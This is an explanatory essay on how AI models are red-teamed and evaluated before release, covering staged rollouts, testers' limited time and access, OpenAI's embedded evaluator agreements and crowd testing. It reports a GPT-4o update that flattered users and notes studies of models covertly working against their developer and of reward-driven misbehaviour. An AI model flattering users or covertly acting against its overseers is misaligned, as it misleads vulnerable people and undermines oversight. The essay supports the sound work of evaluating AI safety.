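Microsoft said in 2023 that it could not improve such a product "solely in the lab". The four cases mostly support this, but people may have been seriously harmed as a result. According to Digital Trends, the Wall Street Journal linked long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. Such links don't prove that the chatbot caused any of them, and some cases also involved other companies' models. People have filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, and a California court has brought several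 mental health cases against OpenAI together in a single proceeding.

Staged release is a compromise in which the developer gives a new model to a small share of users and widens access only if no serious problems appear. If a flaw affects one user in 10,000, it would affect about 50,000 people in a release to 500 million, but about 500 in a first stage limited to 1% of them.

The first stage reveals the flaw only if at least one of those 500 people reports it. If one in 1,000 people who meet the flaw reports it, the developer has only a 39% chance of receiving any report, and will probably release the flaw to everybody. If one in 50 does, the developer can expect about ten reports. For a 95% chance of at least one report, about 3,000 people must meet the flaw at the lower reporting rate and about 150 at the higher one, however rare the flaw is. Better reporting therefore reduces the number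 of people who get hurt before the developer finds out, which is a strong argument for combining staged release with something like Longpre's proposal.

The GPT-4o update shows that an early release stage can also produce misleading results. Its A/B test was a small first release, and the flaw went undetected because OpenAI was measuring approval. In response, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an "alpha" phase for users who volunteer to give direct feedback. Written comments may reveal problems that thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts miss, but people who volunteer to test new software are probably more enthusiastic about it than most users, and few of them may be in distress.

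Some harms also develop too slowly to appear in a short first stage. Emotional dependence on a chatbot can take weeks to form, whereas OpenAI released the GPT-4o update to everyone within two days. In Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT for Teens, only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced any alerts, so a trial of a few days would not have shown how late the alerts came.

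## What testers and organisers report about time, access and cost

Test results don't show everything testers know about their working conditions. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues collected accounts of these conditions in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, written for the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. Between August 2023 and May 2024, they interviewed 26 people, including company staff, academics, government experts, contracted testers and students who had attended public events. They also observed three events: the 2023 challenge at DEF CON, an exercise in which experts tested models on election questions, and a community event in Tulsa, Oklahoma.

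The researchers recruited people through their own networks and then through the first interviewees, and they don't claim the sample is representative. The alliance had also been a partner in the DEF CON event, so its researchers weren't neutral observers of it.

Interviews can show which limits testers felt and what developers told them, but not how many flaws the testers missed or whether they would have found them with more time or a much larger team. Testers also have a reason to stress short contracts and limited access, because they benefit when either improves. Nondisclosure agreements may have kept some of the most informative cases out of the interviews.

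The interviewees who want more testers mostly want different kinds of people. An expert in auditing algorithms thought the general public was more representative of future users than specialists like her. A student at DEF CON asked a chatbot about her small home town in India and got only generalities. She could judge that answer, but few of the other 2,243 participants could have. Another student came closest to the critics' view, saying that a system gets safer as more people try it.

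An expert on AI governance complained that companies recruit people with no training in testing and that nobody checks carefully enough whether their results are valid. A physician who also works on machine learning said that medical exam questions don't reflect how medicine is practised, so a test needs doctors who know where a model is likely to fail.

Cost also affects how often teams test. A safety specialist at one company said her team ran a full exercise only for major releases, because testing every small change would be expensive and would slow down experiments. OpenAI had a similar policy when it released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

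### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before release. According to the article, testers often have to share one access point, and its limit on requests prevents large or thorough tests in the time available. Axios doesn't say how many testers it spoke to or which developers they meant, so it's unclear from the article how common these problems are.

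Group size matters less when testers share a limit on requests. Suppose the access point accepts 10,000 requests a day, and each request has a one in 100,000 chance of exposing a certain flaw. In five days, testers can send 50,000 requests, which gives them a 39% chance of finding the flaw. In three weeks, they can send 210,000, which raises the chance to 88%. These chances are the same for 5 people as for 500 if they use the full limit each day, although the larger group might think of better requests.

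Finding no flaws is also less informative when a test is short. One of Singh's interviewees compared red teaming to a rapid Covid test, in which a positive result is fairly reliable but a negative one is weak evidence. Singh and colleagues also quote James Anderson, who wrote in 1972 that when a team fails to break into a computer system, the system's security is unknown.

Testers especially need time and access when a developer repairs safeguards late. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it said external red teaming had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for cyberattacks. But the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test that final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Although the institute had the necessary expertise, outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the repair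 worked.

Some testers get more access. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors received both early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final model, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. However, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

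Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers face short deadlines and limited access because the arrangement is voluntary. Companies choose whom to let in, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Adding more testers doesn't make the group more independent if they depend on the same goodwill.

Some of the rising costs have little to do with the number of testers. Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, an evaluation company that has been asked to build a harder cybersecurity test from unpublished software vulnerabilities. He told Axios that one such vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. The same money would pay for 1,000 to 2,000 hours of human testing at $50 an hour, but that testing would not supply the vulnerability.

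Discussions at a December 2024 workshop give some support to the view that the number of testers isn't the main limit. CSET (2025) drew on these discussions, which involved people from universities, government and companies. It groups the problems under measurement, scope, transparency and incentives, with no separate category for the number of testers. CSET does warn that testers may not resemble the people whose behaviour they are supposed to represent, and it sees public exercises as a way to involve a broader range of people. Its account can't be read as a survey, because it doesn't say how many people attended or how many backed each idea.

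Several of CSET's proposals would require better access. It suggests testing a model with and without its guardrails to see what they contribute. It also suggests testing whole systems, such as a chatbot that exchanges data with a search engine, because testing the model alone can't reveal failures in that exchange.

### A few people inside the company

One response to these shortages is to give a few outsiders much more access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that most outside assessments rely on public information, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the rest. They want auditors to examine training processes and governance records and to interview staff. Some contributors worked for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, evaluation organisations that stood to gain from such arrangements.

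A case from 2025 suggests that access can help a small team. Experts at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for its users. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that early access helped the team understand how the system was built. But OpenAI was promoting the partnership and chose which success to describe.

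In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published detailed terms. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of their terms.

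| Assessor | What it will examine | Size, length or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on rewards | One run; OpenAI and METR have yet to settle the scope of a second, broader assessment |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
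| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

If Apollo's six people work full time, they will put in about 4,000 hours, slightly more than the estimated 3,700 hours that 339 volunteers spent on Anthropic's public demonstration. The volunteers could try more ideas and languages, but they could not inspect training records. Apollo can compare versions of a model from different stages of training and look for rewards that encouraged bad behaviour. This access is much closer to what a tester needs to establish the cause of a flaw.

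Researchers object that the access is narrower than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks conversations with staff help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't already approved, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

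The agreed topics also leave gaps. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but its first assessment covers one training run, within which it can set its own priorities. thezvi says that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A small team can therefore have excellent access to one possible cause of a flaw while being unable to examine others.

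OpenAI can also limit what the public learns. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the company may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to conceal data merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish a finding based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

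Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The three know the company well but are in a dispute with it. Their criticism is more credible because the agreements contain many of the limits they object to.

### What a large group costs

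The other response to the shortage is to recruit many more testers, usually with less access. A crowd testing for biological or cyber risks may produce information that the developer wants to keep from spreading. Singh and colleagues point to coordinated disclosure, a computer security practice in which whoever finds a flaw tells the developer and allows time for a fix before publishing. If anyone can download a model, though, the testing has to happen before release, because the developer can't recall the copies.

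Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only some of the auditors, on company premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. This arrangement is practical for a team of six but hardly practical for 2,000 people.

Large groups also make it harder to keep an unreleased model confidential. If each tester had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with 50 testers and 86% with 2,000. Nondisclosure agreements may reduce that risk, but they can discourage people from reporting flaws. Contracted testers told Singh and colleagues that they often chose not to raise a safety issue with the company because doing so might bar them from discussing it publicly later.

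Community events are easier to organise after release, when there is less to keep secret. CSET also suggests a staged release in which a small group of users tries an early version first.

Reading the reports also takes a lot of time. If 2,000 people each filed three reports, one judge spending ten minutes on each would need 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks, to read them all once. Collecting many reports also doesn't guarantee depth. Singh and colleagues cite Anthropic's observation that community testing tends to reveal general types of harm rather than specific threats in high-risk areas.

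A responsible AI specialist, whom Singh and colleagues call Paras, said a company can't base a policy on one example because "people push back". Staff therefore look for similar cases and check whether they resemble a known problem. If they don't, someone has to define a new category, which he described as a very slow process. This supports the critics' claim that recognising a systemic flaw requires related failures, but in Paras's account the company's staff collect many of them after the first report.

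To help with the sorting, CSET suggests measuring edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. A program could use it to group near-copies of a jailbreak, but probably not differently worded prompts that exploit the same weakness. A participant in the Tulsa event, where many people were beginners, wanted organisers to teach newcomers in stages to avoid overwhelming them. This might also make beginners' reports easier to use.

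Organisers also have to pay and protect the testers. A security specialist told Singh and colleagues that crowdworkers hurry because they want to get paid, and another practitioner called their unequal treatment a human rights issue. An academic who tests models for several companies said she enjoyed the work but didn't depend on it, unlike people who do these temporary jobs for a living and receive no benefits.

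An expert on AI policy proposed that governments and charitable foundations help pay testers, so that testers depend less on developers. Volunteers who test without permission also need legal protection. A student at DEF CON worried that companies were harvesting participants' data while appearing to listen to communities. Organisers could partly address this by stating beforehand who will keep the conversations and how they may be used.

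Even a good report may not lead to a fix. One academic who had tested a model for a developer learned that the company might use the testers' prompts to update its filters, but never found out whether it had. Singh and colleagues found that companies rarely told outside testers how they had used the findings. This lack of feedback partly supports the critics' premise about narrow patches, though a company may tell 2,000 testers as little as it tells 50.

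Some findings would also be expensive to act on. An auditor said a report might lead to small adjustments but wouldn't justify retraining a large model at a cost of millions of dollars. A specialist who trains models said her customers may retrain them on their own data, and she can't see or control the result. The people who know how to reduce a harm may therefore lack the power to do it.

The policy expert wanted developers to act on the findings about one model before they start training the next. CSET discusses making companies legally liable for harm, but acknowledges that harm is hard to quantify and that liability may not make companies more open. Goodfire has fewer steps between finding a flaw and getting it fixed, because it works directly with the researchers who train OpenAI's models.

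### Who decides what counts as a flaw

Most people would agree that a chatbot shouldn't reveal someone's private data, but they may disagree about whether it represents opposing views fairly. If the developer writes the rules, it imposes its own values. One interviewee objected that this defeats the purpose of recruiting people with different values. Paras found a list of known risks useful, but he had noticed that testers rely on such a list and reproduce familiar problems.

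People can also disagree about fixes. In December 2023, the expert in auditing algorithms told Singh and colleagues that adding varied demographic descriptions to image requests was a reasonable way to reduce stereotypes. Two months later, a similar correction led Gemini to produce inaccurate historical pictures. A tester told to look only for stereotypes might have counted that correction as an improvement.

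Embedded assessors face this question too, because OpenAI has to agree to the scope of their work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own criteria, adjust the scope when new issues emerge, and give the company a chance to correct factual errors. That would give outsiders more say, but a small group of specialists would still be judging on behalf of everyone else.

Singh and colleagues propose starting from a "reasonable expectation of safety". They would ask whether a person expected to be safe, for example when using the system as its rules allow, and whether the public considers that expectation reasonable. They think people need places to discuss these questions and that institutions can't settle them alone.

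In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot had wrongly suggested that a customer could apply for a bereavement discount after booking his flights. The airline argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.
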